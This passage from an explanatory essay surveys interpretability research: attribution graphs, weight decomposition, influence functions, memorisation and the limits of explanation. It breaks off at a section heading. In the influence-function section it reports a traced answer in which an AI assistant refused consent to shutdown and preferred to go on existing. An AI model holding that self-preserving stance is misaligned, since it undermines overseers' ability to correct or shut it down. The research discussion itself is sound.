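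They tried this on Dallas-type questions in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual numbers, where 1 is perfect. The automatic descriptions averaged 0.77 for the prompt's contribution, against 0.78 for human ones, and 0.81 for the effect on the output, against 0.65. The automatic description was clearly worse for what activated the "say Austin" group, scoring 0.44 against 0.67 for the human one. A high score means that a description fits its group on the prompts tested, but it would not show whether a step is missing from the graph.

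Testing a graph by suppressing one part at a time can miss a cause if another part would have produced the same result. Philosophers have a standard puzzle about this problem. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first and breaks it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway, so a test that only removes her throw would suggest that it made no difference.

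*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) examines such a case in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. After "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the correct next word is "Mary". Certain attention heads, the separate units of an attention layer, supply the right name. When researchers disable them, backup heads take over. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how much removing each group reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one in the model's output scores. By the usual method, the main heads had an effect of 0.14 and the backups 0.74. When the researchers held various later components at their normal values so that those components could not compensate, the main heads had the larger effect, at 1.16 against 0.60 for the backups.

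Testing every combination of parts would take far too long. Vaidyanathan and colleagues instead trained a program to find sets of heads that matter together, and tested it on five tasks in three models with up to 8 billion weights. The program was better than the faster standard methods at finding heads whose removal disrupted one task more than the others. Researchers still have to work out what those heads do.

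### Splitting up the weights

The features and arrows in Anthropic's graphs belong to the substitute, which has its own weights. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the original weights instead. The project came mainly from Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally. The researchers used a language model with four layers and 67 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. They took all 24 of its tables of weights, other than those that convert words into activations and back, and split them into simple components that add up to the originals.

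The six-unit network's weight table was a sum of outer products, one for each stored pattern. Goodfire's method tries to split a network's weights back into the separate terms of a similar sum. Because each component is an outer product, it detects one pattern in the activations it receives and writes another pattern to the next stage of the network.

The difficulty is that the same table can split in many ways. Take a table with the rows (2, 0) and (0, 2), which doubles whatever it receives:

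| | Rows of first component | Rows of second component | Outputs of the two components for the input (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split A | (1, 1) and (1, 1) | (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | (2, 2) and (0, 0) |
| Split B | (2, 0) and (0, 0) | (0, 0) and (0, 2) | (2, 0) and (0, 2) |

Both splits give the correct total of (2, 2). But if the network only receives (1, 1) or (1, −1), Split A needs only one component to handle either input, while Split B needs both. Goodfire's method favors splits like A, which use as few components as possible for each input.

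It also requires that the components an input doesn't need can be weakened or removed in any combination without changing the output. If one component adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so both count as needed. Without this rule, a decomposition could have a separate made-up component for each training text, designed to reproduce the model's output on that text. It would match the model perfectly on the training data but reveal nothing about how the model works.

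The researchers trained another network to estimate which components the model needs for each input. Going by the dimensions they give, this network has several hundred million weights, far more than the model itself. They allowed for 38,912 components, of which 9,972 were used. On average, the model needed 205 of those 9,972, or about 2%, at each token.

### Measuring the share that has been explained

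To find out how much of the model's ability those 205 components account for, Bushnaq and colleagues measured its loss in predicting the next token. They then looked up how much of its training compute the original model had used when it had the same loss. The table also converts each loss into a typical probability for the correct token.

| What remains of the model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | Share of training needed to reach the same loss |
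|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 6.7% | 100% |
| All components | 2.72 | 6.6% | 82.4% |
| Needed components, with the rest weakened at random | 2.84 | 5.8% | 26.9% |
| Every component judged at all necessary | 2.94 | 5.3% | 11.8% |
| Only components judged more than half necessary | 3.02 | 4.9% | 8.0% |

A model with only the needed components is therefore as good as the original was after 8–27% of its training, depending on how the researchers treat the other components. This measure is severe because loss falls quickly at the start of training and slowly later, so even a rise from 2.71 to 2.72 is equivalent to losing almost a fifth of the training. But a measure that ignored small differences in loss would leave out most of what the model learned in the later stages.

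Bushnaq and colleagues know of only one comparable figure, from GPT-4. Replacing the activations of one of its layers with 16 million features made it perform like a model with 10% of GPT-4's training. They note that the comparison is fair only if both models used their training with similar efficiency.

These percentages measure something different from Anthropic's. The quarter is the share of prompts for which researchers were satisfied with a graph, and the 50% for the 18-layer model is how often two networks chose the same token. Researchers have no agreed scale for how much of a network's computation an explanation covers. The formulas that Nanda and colleagues found for modular addition came much closer to reproducing the network they described.

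The results were much worse when Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the most damaging way to weaken the supposedly unneeded components. They measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original ones, on a scale where 0 means no change and a model that gave all 50,277 tokens equal probability would score at most about 10.8. The score was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching, 3.8 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. Weakening components that the method had marked as unnecessary could therefore make the model far worse than one that guesses at random.

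This does not prove the decomposition is wrong. In a network with superposition, the inactive components may each add a little noise that normally cancels out. A search can select for removal the components whose noise pushes one way, so that the remaining noise adds up instead of cancelling. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that an explanation need not survive every such attack, but they can't say how robust it should be, and they consider their own result not robust enough.

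### When a simple graph misleads

Bushnaq and colleagues also drew attribution graphs of their components. In the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the model gave "her" a probability of 58.6% after "lost". They first looked for a small set of components that still predicted "her" with all the others removed, and found six. These formed two clear paths. One carried the information that a princess is female from "princess" to the next word, and the other used the verb "lost" to predict a pronoun.

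With only these six components, the probability of "her" rose to 89.5%, much higher than in the full model. The researchers then required the prediction to hold up against harmful combinations of the other components as well. This took 150 components, and such combinations could still reduce the probability to 44.3%. The two simple paths were also the strongest in the larger graph, so they are part of the explanation, but they leave out most of the components that affect the answer. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the same problem affects much of the earlier research that looked for small circuits by removing everything else.

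Even the graph with 150 components records only how strongly one component influenced another on this sentence. It omits the rules that connect them, which a description of the computation would have to include. Nobody could use the graph alone to calculate the model's output, or to work out what would happen if "princess" became "prince".

The strength of an arrow can also be misleading. Bushnaq and colleagues calculate it from the effect of a very small change. Suppose an attention head already draws almost entirely on the right word. Slightly weakening the signal that directs it there hardly changes anything, so the arrow is faint, but removing the signal could make the head draw on a different word.

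Working with the weights covers attention, which Anthropic's graphs do not. For example, one component responds to verbs such as "is", and another to the word "it". Together they make the model attend from the verb back to "it", often even when the "it" belongs to an unrelated earlier sentence. Components like these usually spread over several attention heads, so studying one head at a time would show only part of what they do.

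Someone who understands a component should also be able to change it with predictable results. The researchers picked one that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but seldom to a colon elsewhere. They replaced its output pattern with the one for the letter "o", and the model began to turn emoticons into surprised faces. They admit they chose an easy case. Ordinary further training on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects.

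### Models built to be legible

Developers could design models that are easier to follow, since finished models are so difficult to take apart. Guide Labs, an AI company, did this with Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe first compiling a list of more than 33,000 concepts that people can understand. They then trained a program to label text with these concepts and used it on over a trillion tokens.

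Steerling has an extra layer just before its output, trained to represent the labelled concepts. The score of each possible next token is an exact sum of contributions from the concepts and from a remainder that has no human label. In an invented example, a token might score 3, with 1.5 from "contract law", 0.5 from "formal style" and 1 from the remainder. An engineer can change the output by strengthening or weakening a concept, without retraining the model.

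The additional layer accounts for 4% of the weights, and the company calculates that this would fall below 1% in the largest models. It also trained many smaller models with and without the layer, across a thousandfold range of computing. It reports that the layer reduced performance slightly, that this reduction did not grow with scale, and that larger models' internal concepts matched the human labels more closely.

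Steerling's average score on standard tests was within about 10% of those of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing in training. This comparison doesn't show how much making the model easier to interpret lowers its score, because less training would lower any model's score. The runs with and without the additional layer are better evidence, but all these figures come from the company itself. The share of weights also doesn't account for the work of labelling a trillion tokens.

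The exact sum covers only the last step. It can show that "contract law" raised a word's score, but not how the prompt activated that concept in the ordinary transformer below the additional layer. To explain that, researchers would still have to trace the answer through the transformer, much as they did with Haiku. And if most of a word's score comes from the remainder, the sum is still exact but doesn't explain the score in human terms.

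## Tracing an answer back to training examples

Attribution graphs explain an answer by the steps inside the model. We can also explain an answer by the training examples it depended on. Those examples were easy to find for the six-unit network because its weights could be split by example, but nobody can split a language model's weights that way. The direct way to find out whether a document mattered is to retrain the model without it and compare the answers, but that takes a full training run for every document.

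### Influence functions

An influence function, a tool from statistics, estimates how an answer would change if one training example *z* counted slightly more:

influence of *z* on *f* = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here *f* is usually the logarithm of the probability the model gives the answer, and L(z) is the error on *z*. ∇ means the slope with respect to every weight. So ∇L(z) determines which way the weights would move if *z* counted more, and ∇f shows whether that movement would make the answer more likely. H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the average training error curves as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, shrinks any movement that would quickly raise the error on the training data as a whole.

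A very simple network has one weight, which multiplies the input. Its three training examples all have the input 1, and their correct outputs are 1, 2 and 6. The average squared error is smallest when the weight is 3, so the trained network answers 3 to a new input of 1. For the example with output 6, ∇L is 2 × (3 − 6) = −6, H is 2 and ∇f is 1, which gives an influence of 3. A second copy of that example would add a third of its error to the average, so the formula predicts that the answer would rise by 3 × ⅓ = 1, to 4. Retraining gives 3.75. If the example is removed, the formula predicts 2 and retraining gives 1.5. The estimate is exact only for very small changes.

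Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, made the calculation feasible for language models with up to 52 billion weights. The full H for the largest model would have 52 billion rows and 52 billion columns, so they treated the layers as independent and approximated each layer's part of H using much smaller tables. They also treated the attention weights as fixed. They searched only part of the training data, because calculating ∇L for every sequence would have taken as much computation as the original training.

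More seriously, the formula assumes that training has reached a single best setting of the weights. Large networks have many equally good settings, and developers usually stop before reaching any of them. Earlier studies had found influence functions inaccurate for such networks. Grosse and colleagues therefore asked only how the finished model's weights would shift if it also had to fit *z* better, with a penalty for moving far from its present weights and outputs. Their estimates matched this shift well in tests, but they did not test how well the shift reflects a full training run. They expect it to miss large reorganisations such as grokking.

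### What larger models draw on

In one of the traced answers, an AI assistant did not consent to being shut down and said it would prefer to continue existing and learning. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential training sequences shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer, but were about subjects such as Anglican churches in colonial America. For the 52-billion-weight model, the top sequence was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer called Hal pleads with the crew to stay, and another described a man close to death in a desert. The assistant was a larger model with further training, so these sequences help explain how a model of this kind could give such an answer, but not why the assistant gave it.

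Influence also depended heavily on word order. A training sequence had much influence only if phrases related to the question came before phrases related to the answer, and reversing the order reduced its influence almost to zero.

An influence of 1 means that adding a copy of a training sequence to the training data would multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. Grosse and colleagues plotted scores for eight answers. No sequence reached 1, and values above 0.1 were rare. When the assistant rejected a proposal to trade helpfulness against harmlessness, the most influential sequence in the largest model scored 0.126, which means that adding a copy would make the answer about 13% more likely. In the 22-billion-weight model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the question.

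### Documents with the answer or documents with the method

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) used influence functions to test whether models solve mathematical problems by recalling solutions or by applying a method learned from other problems. The study used two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion weights. Each model received 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line through two points. For every question, the researchers ranked the same 5 million training documents by influence and searched the highest-ranked ones.

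| What the search found | 7B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical questions with the answer in the top 500 | 7.4% | 0% |
| Slope questions with a method for finding slopes in the top 100 | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

One influential document for the slope questions was JavaScript code that calculates (y2 − y1)/(x2 − x1). A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, whereas the influential documents mostly differed from one factual question to the next. The slope questions' similar appearance does not fully explain this overlap, since similar-looking questions that needed no calculation mostly did not share influential documents.

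The missing answers are weaker evidence than they appear in the table. Ruis and colleagues searched a random part of the data to check whether the answers were there at all. They found solution steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, in documents that had not ranked highly. They found only three such steps for the slopes and equations, so there may have been little to retrieve for those. The 5 million documents were also only a sample, and the researchers concede that the models could have relied on rare documents outside it, though they think this unlikely for such simple arithmetic.

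In the 35B model, the top documents had a slightly larger share of the influence for reasoning than for facts. The researchers had expected the opposite, because influence should be spread more evenly if reasoning draws on a broad range of documents. They suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorise it, or that the difference is noise.

### What later experiments confirm and correct

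The best support for the procedural account comes from experiments that change the training data rather than rank it. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) replaced 0.09% of the training data of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, with synthetic school mathematics problems. The new model then solved problems more complex than any it had trained on, including one that needed 11 steps, so it can't have copied those solutions from the synthetic problems. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) applied influence functions to the later fine-tuning stage, which Ruis and colleagues had left out, and found that hard mathematics and easy code helped reasoning in both fields.

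The account of facts needs more correction. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran what they describe as the first systematic test of influence functions in pretraining to use retraining. They trained one model on all the data and a second on the same data minus every sentence they could find with a particular property, then kept the questions that only the first model got right. If influence functions work, the most influential examples for those questions should come largely from the removed sentences.

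The ten most influential training examples shared the relevant property more often for some properties than for others. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of them had the right construction. For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", at most 30% did, while an ordinary keyword search scored 100%. For facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, the figure was at most 35% in one body of text and 26% in Wikipedia.

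Low figures do not necessarily mean that the method failed. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive but may still help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". With one of the methods on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten examples for a fact mentioned only one of its two names, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. Results from the retrained model suggest that sentences with only one name can help. Almost every sentence that named both had been removed from its training data, yet by the paper's figures it still got right about 400 of the roughly 660 facts that the first model did, although the filter may have missed some sentences. But some of the top examples were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which Sindlinger and colleagues attribute to an adjustment that favours short texts. The models were small, and each was trained only once.

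*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) avoids the problem of indirect evidence by using invented facts, which a model can learn only from the documents that state them. Redundant documents and distractors still made attribution worse. Redundancy is also a problem for the definition of influence, because if ten documents state a fact, removing any one of them may change nothing, just as Billy's rock would have broken the bottle without Suzy's. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers removed or reweighted the data. In a fine-tuning test by Ruis and colleagues, however, removing the influential documents and retraining lowered accuracy significantly more than removing random ones.

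### An answer as a sum over all the training examples

Influence functions start from the finished model. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, followed the whole of training instead. He proved that if the steps of gradient descent are small enough, the output for a new input *x* is approximately

b + a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + … + aₘK(x, xₘ)

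with one term for each of the *m* training examples. The starting value *b* is the untrained network's output for *x*. K, the path kernel, measures how similarly the outputs for two inputs respond to small changes in the weights, added up over the course of training. The factor *a* reflects how strongly the error on that example was pushing the weights.

The one-weight network that illustrated gradient descent shows where the terms come from. Its weight began at 1, so its output for a new input of 5 began at 5. It trained on the input 2, whose correct output was 6. If the weight rises by 1, the output for 2 rises by 2 and the output for 5 rises by 5, so the similarity of the two inputs is 2 × 5 = 10. At the first step, the error on the training example falls at a rate of 8 per unit rise in its output. With the step size of 0.05, the output for 5 rises by 0.05 × 8 × 10 = 4, to 9. The second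 step adds 2.4. All the steps together add 10, bringing the final answer to 15.

In this network the similarity stays at 10 throughout training. In a deep network it changes at every step, because the effect of changing one weight depends on all the other weights, which every earlier example has helped to set. The factors *a* also depend on the new input. An ordinary kernel machine keeps some of its training examples and gives each a fixed importance for every question, so a person could look through the list. A deep network has no such list, and calculating the terms for one answer requires the record of the entire training run, because the sum includes every example in it.

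Domingos concludes that his result makes networks much easier to interpret and casts doubt on the view that they discover new representations. The theorem is too general to support these conclusions. The formula would hold for a modular-addition network trained by plain gradient descent in small steps, both while the network was memorising sums and after it had found a general method. The formula resembles direct fit, except that training creates the measure of similarity. Domingos himself points out that the peaks of a sine wave can be far apart as inputs but close together by this measure.

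His proof assumes very small steps. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) extends it to step sizes that change during training, but developers train language models with more complicated procedures than plain gradient descent.

### How a model comes to recite a passage

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, used a related formula that is exact for steps of ordinary size. They applied it to Pythia, a family of open language models with saved copies from throughout training. The formula splits the effect of an update on a passage into three factors:

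change in loss = −(sensitivity of the passage) × (size of the update) × (alignment)

Alignment ranges from −1 to 1. It is positive if the update moves the weights in a direction that makes the passage more likely, and negative if that direction makes the passage less likely.

A passage counted as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, continued with exactly the next 32. In the model with a billion weights, alignment between a passage and the update from its own occurrence averaged 0.3 to 0.4 for memorised passages that occurred more than five times in the training data, about 0.25 for those that occurred five times or fewer, and 0.18 for passages the model did not memorise. Training on other text tended to erase the frequent passages, so the model had to be trained on them repeatedly. On average, it barely affected the rare ones, which may be why a few occurrences were enough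 for the model to memorise them.

Much of the memorisation happened early. The loss on frequent memorised passages diverged from the loss on other passages by step 256, and the loss on rare ones did so by step 1,000, both within the first 1% of training. Using measurements from step 10,000, Eichin and colleagues predicted which passages the final model would memorise with 90.6% accuracy, compared with 84.4% using the loss alone. They could also stop the model from reciting memorised passages by setting a very small share of its internal weights to zero, with little effect on the loss for other passages.

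For each model, the researchers inserted 128 passages into a batch of text at each saved copy and calculated what a single update would do. The calculation left out one part of the real training procedure and estimated another. The results therefore describe what a passage would have contributed at each stage, not the effect of its actual occurrences in training.

Pythia's basic grammar improved over the same early period. In modular addition, memorisation came first. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, found the opposite order in small transformers trained on artificial grammars. A model that knew one of these grammars perfectly, but not which strings had been in its training data, would need about 20.9 bits to encode a string. At first, the number of bits the transformers needed fell towards this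 value for familiar and new strings together. Later, the larger models needed fewer bits than this for familiar strings and got worse on new ones. The order does not seem to be fixed, so a researcher probably cannot infer from the stage of training whether an answer came from memory.

### When the list is too long to read

Even a recited passage, which seems like the easiest kind of answer to trace, may not come from a single document. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes research on "mosaic memory", in which a model pieces a passage together from many texts that only partly match it.

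For most answers the list would be far longer. In a scan of 10 million sequences, the top 1% is 100,000 sequences of 512 tokens each. Someone reading one a minute for eight hours a day would need about seven months to finish, and those sequences would account for only 12% to 52% of the positive influence, according to Grosse and colleagues' figures. They suspect that this measure understates how concentrated influence is, but even a list a hundred times shorter would have 1,000 entries, each with a tiny effect. Even if the list were accurate, someone who read it all might still have no idea why the model gave that answer.

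Researchers make such a list usable by describing what its top entries have in common. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that explanation is the distinctive use of these methods, and this seems right for explanations that name kinds of training data. "The model learned to find slopes from worked examples and code" is short and, given Ruis and colleagues' evidence, probably true. But this explanation applies to every slope question they asked, so it could not explain why the model got one of them wrong.

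## Proofs and arguments that full explanation is out of reach

Researchers who trace answers through a network's features, weights or training data have so far explained them only partly. Some argue that a complete explanation is impossible, for at least four reasons that people often treat as one. A network's knowledge may be too intricate to describe briefly. Finding its circuits may take too much computing. Several incompatible explanations may pass the same tests. Scores for the importance of each input may not reveal how the network behaves. These claims are independent, so each needs its own evidence.

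### Games with few rules and games with many

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows just three rules can never lose. Go has very roughly 10¹⁶⁰⁰ reasonably likely games by their estimate, and nobody knows a short set of rules for judging a position. People have long tried to distil Go into instruction books, largely without success. Any short book would leave out rules that would improve a player's game a lot.

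Lillicrap and Kording therefore expect a network that plays Go well to be as complicated as Go, and a network with broad knowledge to be as complicated as the world. They point out that adults know balloons are made of rubber or foil and are often held by children and clowns. No general principle implies these facts, so anyone who knows them has to store them. But people do understand the program that trains a network, which can be under 100 lines long. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that, at least for now, we understand networks best through their architecture, training goal and learning rule. They suggest that any better description should let a programmer write an equally capable network without training it.

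The modular-addition network supports the view that a network's task determines how long a description of the network has to be. It has about 227,000 weights, but a few formulas describe nearly everything it does, because modular addition is a simple task, closer to tic-tac-toe than to Go.

Understanding the learning rule is not enough for many purposes, though. Pomerleau knew exactly how he had trained his network, but he did not learn from this that it was steering by the grass. A single decision may also have a short explanation even if the whole network does not, because most of what the network has learned may be irrelevant to that decision. For example, most of what a language model has learned about balloons has no bearing on its answer to a question about the capital of Texas.

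### Yampolskiy's stronger claim

Yampolskiy (2019) argues in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* that some decisions of very advanced AI systems cannot be explained, even in principle. He calls a decision unexplainable if no explanation of it is both 100% accurate and comprehensible. He imagines a network that uses 100 facts about an applicant to decide on a mortgage. An explanation with all 100 facts and all the weights is just a copy of the network. One with only the two most important facts is easy to follow, but it leaves out the other 98, and the decision might have been different without them.

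Yampolskiy supports this with a counting argument about compression. There are eight strings of three bits but only seven shorter strings, including the empty one, so no method can shorten all eight without giving two of them the same shortened version. The same is true for strings of any length, and fewer than one in 500 can be shortened by ten bits or more. Yampolskiy treats a decision, together with the data and model behind it, as one long string, and concludes that some decisions have no shorter exact description.

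The counting argument is correct, but it covers all possible strings, and training does not choose a network from them at random. Wilson's bounds are useful because networks trained on real data often compress well. The argument proves that incompressible strings exist, but not that any trained network is one of them.

Yampolskiy also argues that a human mind has a limited number of states, so it can't fully understand a mind with far more. But people don't need a separate mental state for everything a system can do in order to understand it. Someone who has learned to add on paper understands how to add any pair of 100-digit numbers, although there are far too many such sums to go through.

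The mortgage example is more convincing than either of these arguments because it shows a conflict between accuracy and length. Yampolskiy points out that engineers could in principle convert any network into a huge set of "if" statements. People could read each statement but still wouldn't understand the whole. However, few explanations in medicine or engineering would meet his demand for 100% accuracy, and people still find them useful.

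### Compressed does not mean understood

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a reason to be more hopeful. A network can generalise only by using structure in its training data, and they equate structure with compressibility. For example, a long series of measurements of an ideal pendulum reduces to one equation and the pendulum's starting conditions. A network that handles new cases well has found such regularities, so it can't be just a collection of unrelated facts.

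This leaves open how long the description would be. Lillicrap and Kording report that, as of 2019, researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. ImageNet has 1.28 million training photographs, so that is less than one number for every twelve photographs, and the network has clearly found a great deal of structure. But reading the numbers aloud at one per second would take 28 hours, and a listener still wouldn't know how the network recognises a cat. Both sides can therefore be right, because a description can be far shorter than the data and still be far too long for a person to understand.

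Even a short explanation can be hard to follow. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. The reader also needs the right concepts, just as the formulas for modular addition help only someone who knows about sines and cosines. A network might even use what they call alien concepts, which nobody could translate into human terms. They conjecture that people can understand what networks learn. The strong form of the conjecture covers everything important in a network's behaviour, and the weak form covers most of it. They leave arguments for both forms to future work.

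Researchers therefore still don't know whether large models have a complete description that people could follow. The balloon argument makes one seem unlikely, at least for a model with broad knowledge. But no theorem rules one out, and Lillicrap and Kording accept that people may one day understand a network trained on ImageNet.

### The cost of finding a circuit

Even if a short explanation exists, someone has to find it. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how quickly the work of finding one grows with the size of the network. In one of their problems, the researcher has a network, one input and a size limit, and must find a circuit within that limit that gives the same output as the whole network on that input when all other units are removed.

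The obvious method is to try every possible set of units. ALVINN's five hidden units form only 32 sets, but a hundred units form about 10³⁰. A computer that tested a billion sets per second would need about 40 trillion years to test them all.

A cleverer method might avoid most of these tests, but nobody knows one that always finds a solution quickly. Adolfi and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, which means that its solutions are quick to check and that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in a large family, none of which anyone knows how to solve quickly in all cases. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

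The problem is even harder if the circuit has to match the network on every possible input. Even checking a proposed circuit can then be very slow, because a mismatch on a single input would disprove it, and an image of just 960 black-or-white pixels has 2⁹⁶⁰ possible versions. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why some published circuits match a model on the researchers' test data but fail elsewhere.

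They also proved that it is hard to find a small set of units whose removal changes the output, or a small set that controls the output when researchers copy in its activations from another input. These problems generally remain hard even if the network has few layers, if researchers accept a circuit that is only close to the smallest size, or if they accept a method that is usually but not always right.

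Some related problems are easy. A researcher can quickly find units that respond strongly to every example of one concept and weakly to every example of another. The researcher can also find a circuit that reproduces the output and contains at least one unit known to be essential, by switching off units one at a time until the output changes, then switching the last one back on. The units still on form the circuit, and the last one is essential to it. This takes at most one test per unit.

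A circuit found this way may contain many useless units. Checking the remaining units one by one would not always remove them, because if two units cancel each other out, the researcher may be able to remove both but not either alone. According to Adolfi and colleagues, a popular automatic method called ACDC has this limitation. It tests one part of the network at a time and removes the part if doing so has little effect, so it is good at finding circuits that work but unlikely to find the smallest one.

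Backup parts, like those in GPT-2, also raise the question of whether removing any combination of units from a group would change the output. This is hard to check for large groups, but twenty units have only about a million combinations, which a computer can test one by one if the network is small.

### What worst-case hardness means

A hardness proof shows that no method is both fast and correct for every network and every input, if most computer scientists are right about which problems are hard. This is a claim about the worst case, so it doesn't show that any particular network is hard to explain. Such proofs usually show that some networks encode problems already known to be hard, and ordinary training may never produce such networks.

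People often solve NP-complete problems in practice. The best-known NP-complete problem is satisfiability, which asks whether a long list of conditions can all be true at once, and existing programs solve many large examples. Adolfi and colleagues point out that several of the single-input circuit problems can be translated into satisfiability, so researchers could try using these programs to solve them. They write that their results should not stop people from trying to interpret networks.

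They studied the worst case because too little is known about trained networks to assume anything more favourable. They accept that real networks could have structure that makes the search easier, but say the evidence so far suggests otherwise, because existing methods often find circuits that are unfaithful or larger than necessary. This evidence is not very strong, since a poor method can also fail on an easy problem.

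The proofs are also about searching, which a person with the right idea may not need to do. Nanda and colleagues, for example, recognised the mathematics of modular addition in the weights without testing every set of hidden units. Nobody knows how often this is possible in large models. Even if a computer found the smallest circuit for a decision, people might not be able to understand it.

### One tiny network with 45,702 explanations

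If a network is small enough, researchers can try every possibility. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. It computed "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 but not both. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

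| A | B | At least one | Not both | Only A | Only B | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Méloux and colleagues counted the explanations of this network that would pass the field's usual tests. They removed parts of the network in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to interpret each unit in these circuits as a simple logical step, such as "and" or "or", that was consistent with its activations. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations, or 45,543 in total across all the circuits.

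They also worked in the other direction, starting with the two methods in the table and looking for units that carried out their steps. To test a match, they copied activations from one input to another. Suppose certain units represent "at least one". The researchers run the network on (0, 0), but give those units the activations they have on (0, 1). "At least one" is now true and "not both" is still true, so the output should change from 0 to 1. They found 159 ways of matching steps to units that passed every such test, including matches for both methods.

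This network therefore had 45,702 explanations that passed, and most of them were incompatible because they involved different steps or placed the same steps in different units. Keeping only the simplest explanations still left more than one.

When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the typical number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, although they counted only the smaller circuits. None of the networks had exactly one interpretation. Networks trained on several logical functions at once had fewer explanations, which suggests that some of the ambiguity came from giving a trivial task to a network with spare capacity. But a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

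The network does only one set of calculations for each input, and a computer can list them. The ambiguity arises when people summarise this list, because they have to decide what to leave out and how to describe the rest. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network has a single ideal explanation, given by its internal structure. If so, the XOR experiment shows that the usual tests are too weak to identify it. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests, in which researchers would have to account for all of a network's internal states and justify leaving any part out of the explanation. But they also consider whether people need a unique explanation if several are equally good for predicting and controlling the network.

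### Competing circuits in language models

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits in a language model can reproduce the same behaviour while having little in common. This happens because many parts of the network each add a little to the output. If four parts add 5, 4, 3 and 2 to an answer's score, and the answer needs more than 6 to win, then the parts that add 5 and 2 form one sufficient circuit, and the parts that add 4 and 3 form another.

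Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, looked for competing circuits in five Pythia models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion weights. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by predicting D after seeing A B C D and later A B C. An automatic search found 75 circuits, some for tokens common in the training data and some for rare ones.

The circuits for common and rare tokens had different connections, but connections found only with one group of tokens also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most of the token groups achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches with similar tokens also produced different circuits, so different connections don't necessarily mean that the models handle common and rare tokens differently. As a check, the researchers trained small transformers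 to use two different rules, and the same tests detected that difference.

Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one of many equivalent sets of connections. This is a milder problem than the one in the XOR network, where the explanations gave different steps. If 75 diagrams all describe one mechanism, a researcher can use any of them to understand it, as long as nobody treats the exact connections as important.

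Other results are less reassuring. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports circuits that differed in what they did as well as in their connections. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of a reported group of units in several language models. Alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less so when it was confident. Setting units to zero also led to completely different conclusions than giving the same units activations from other inputs.

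An explanation of one network may also fail for another that behaves identically. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined 30 small networks that had learned to track whether the number of ones in a sequence was odd or even. All were 100% accurate, but the smallest group of units that reliably carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

### Scoring inputs by their importance

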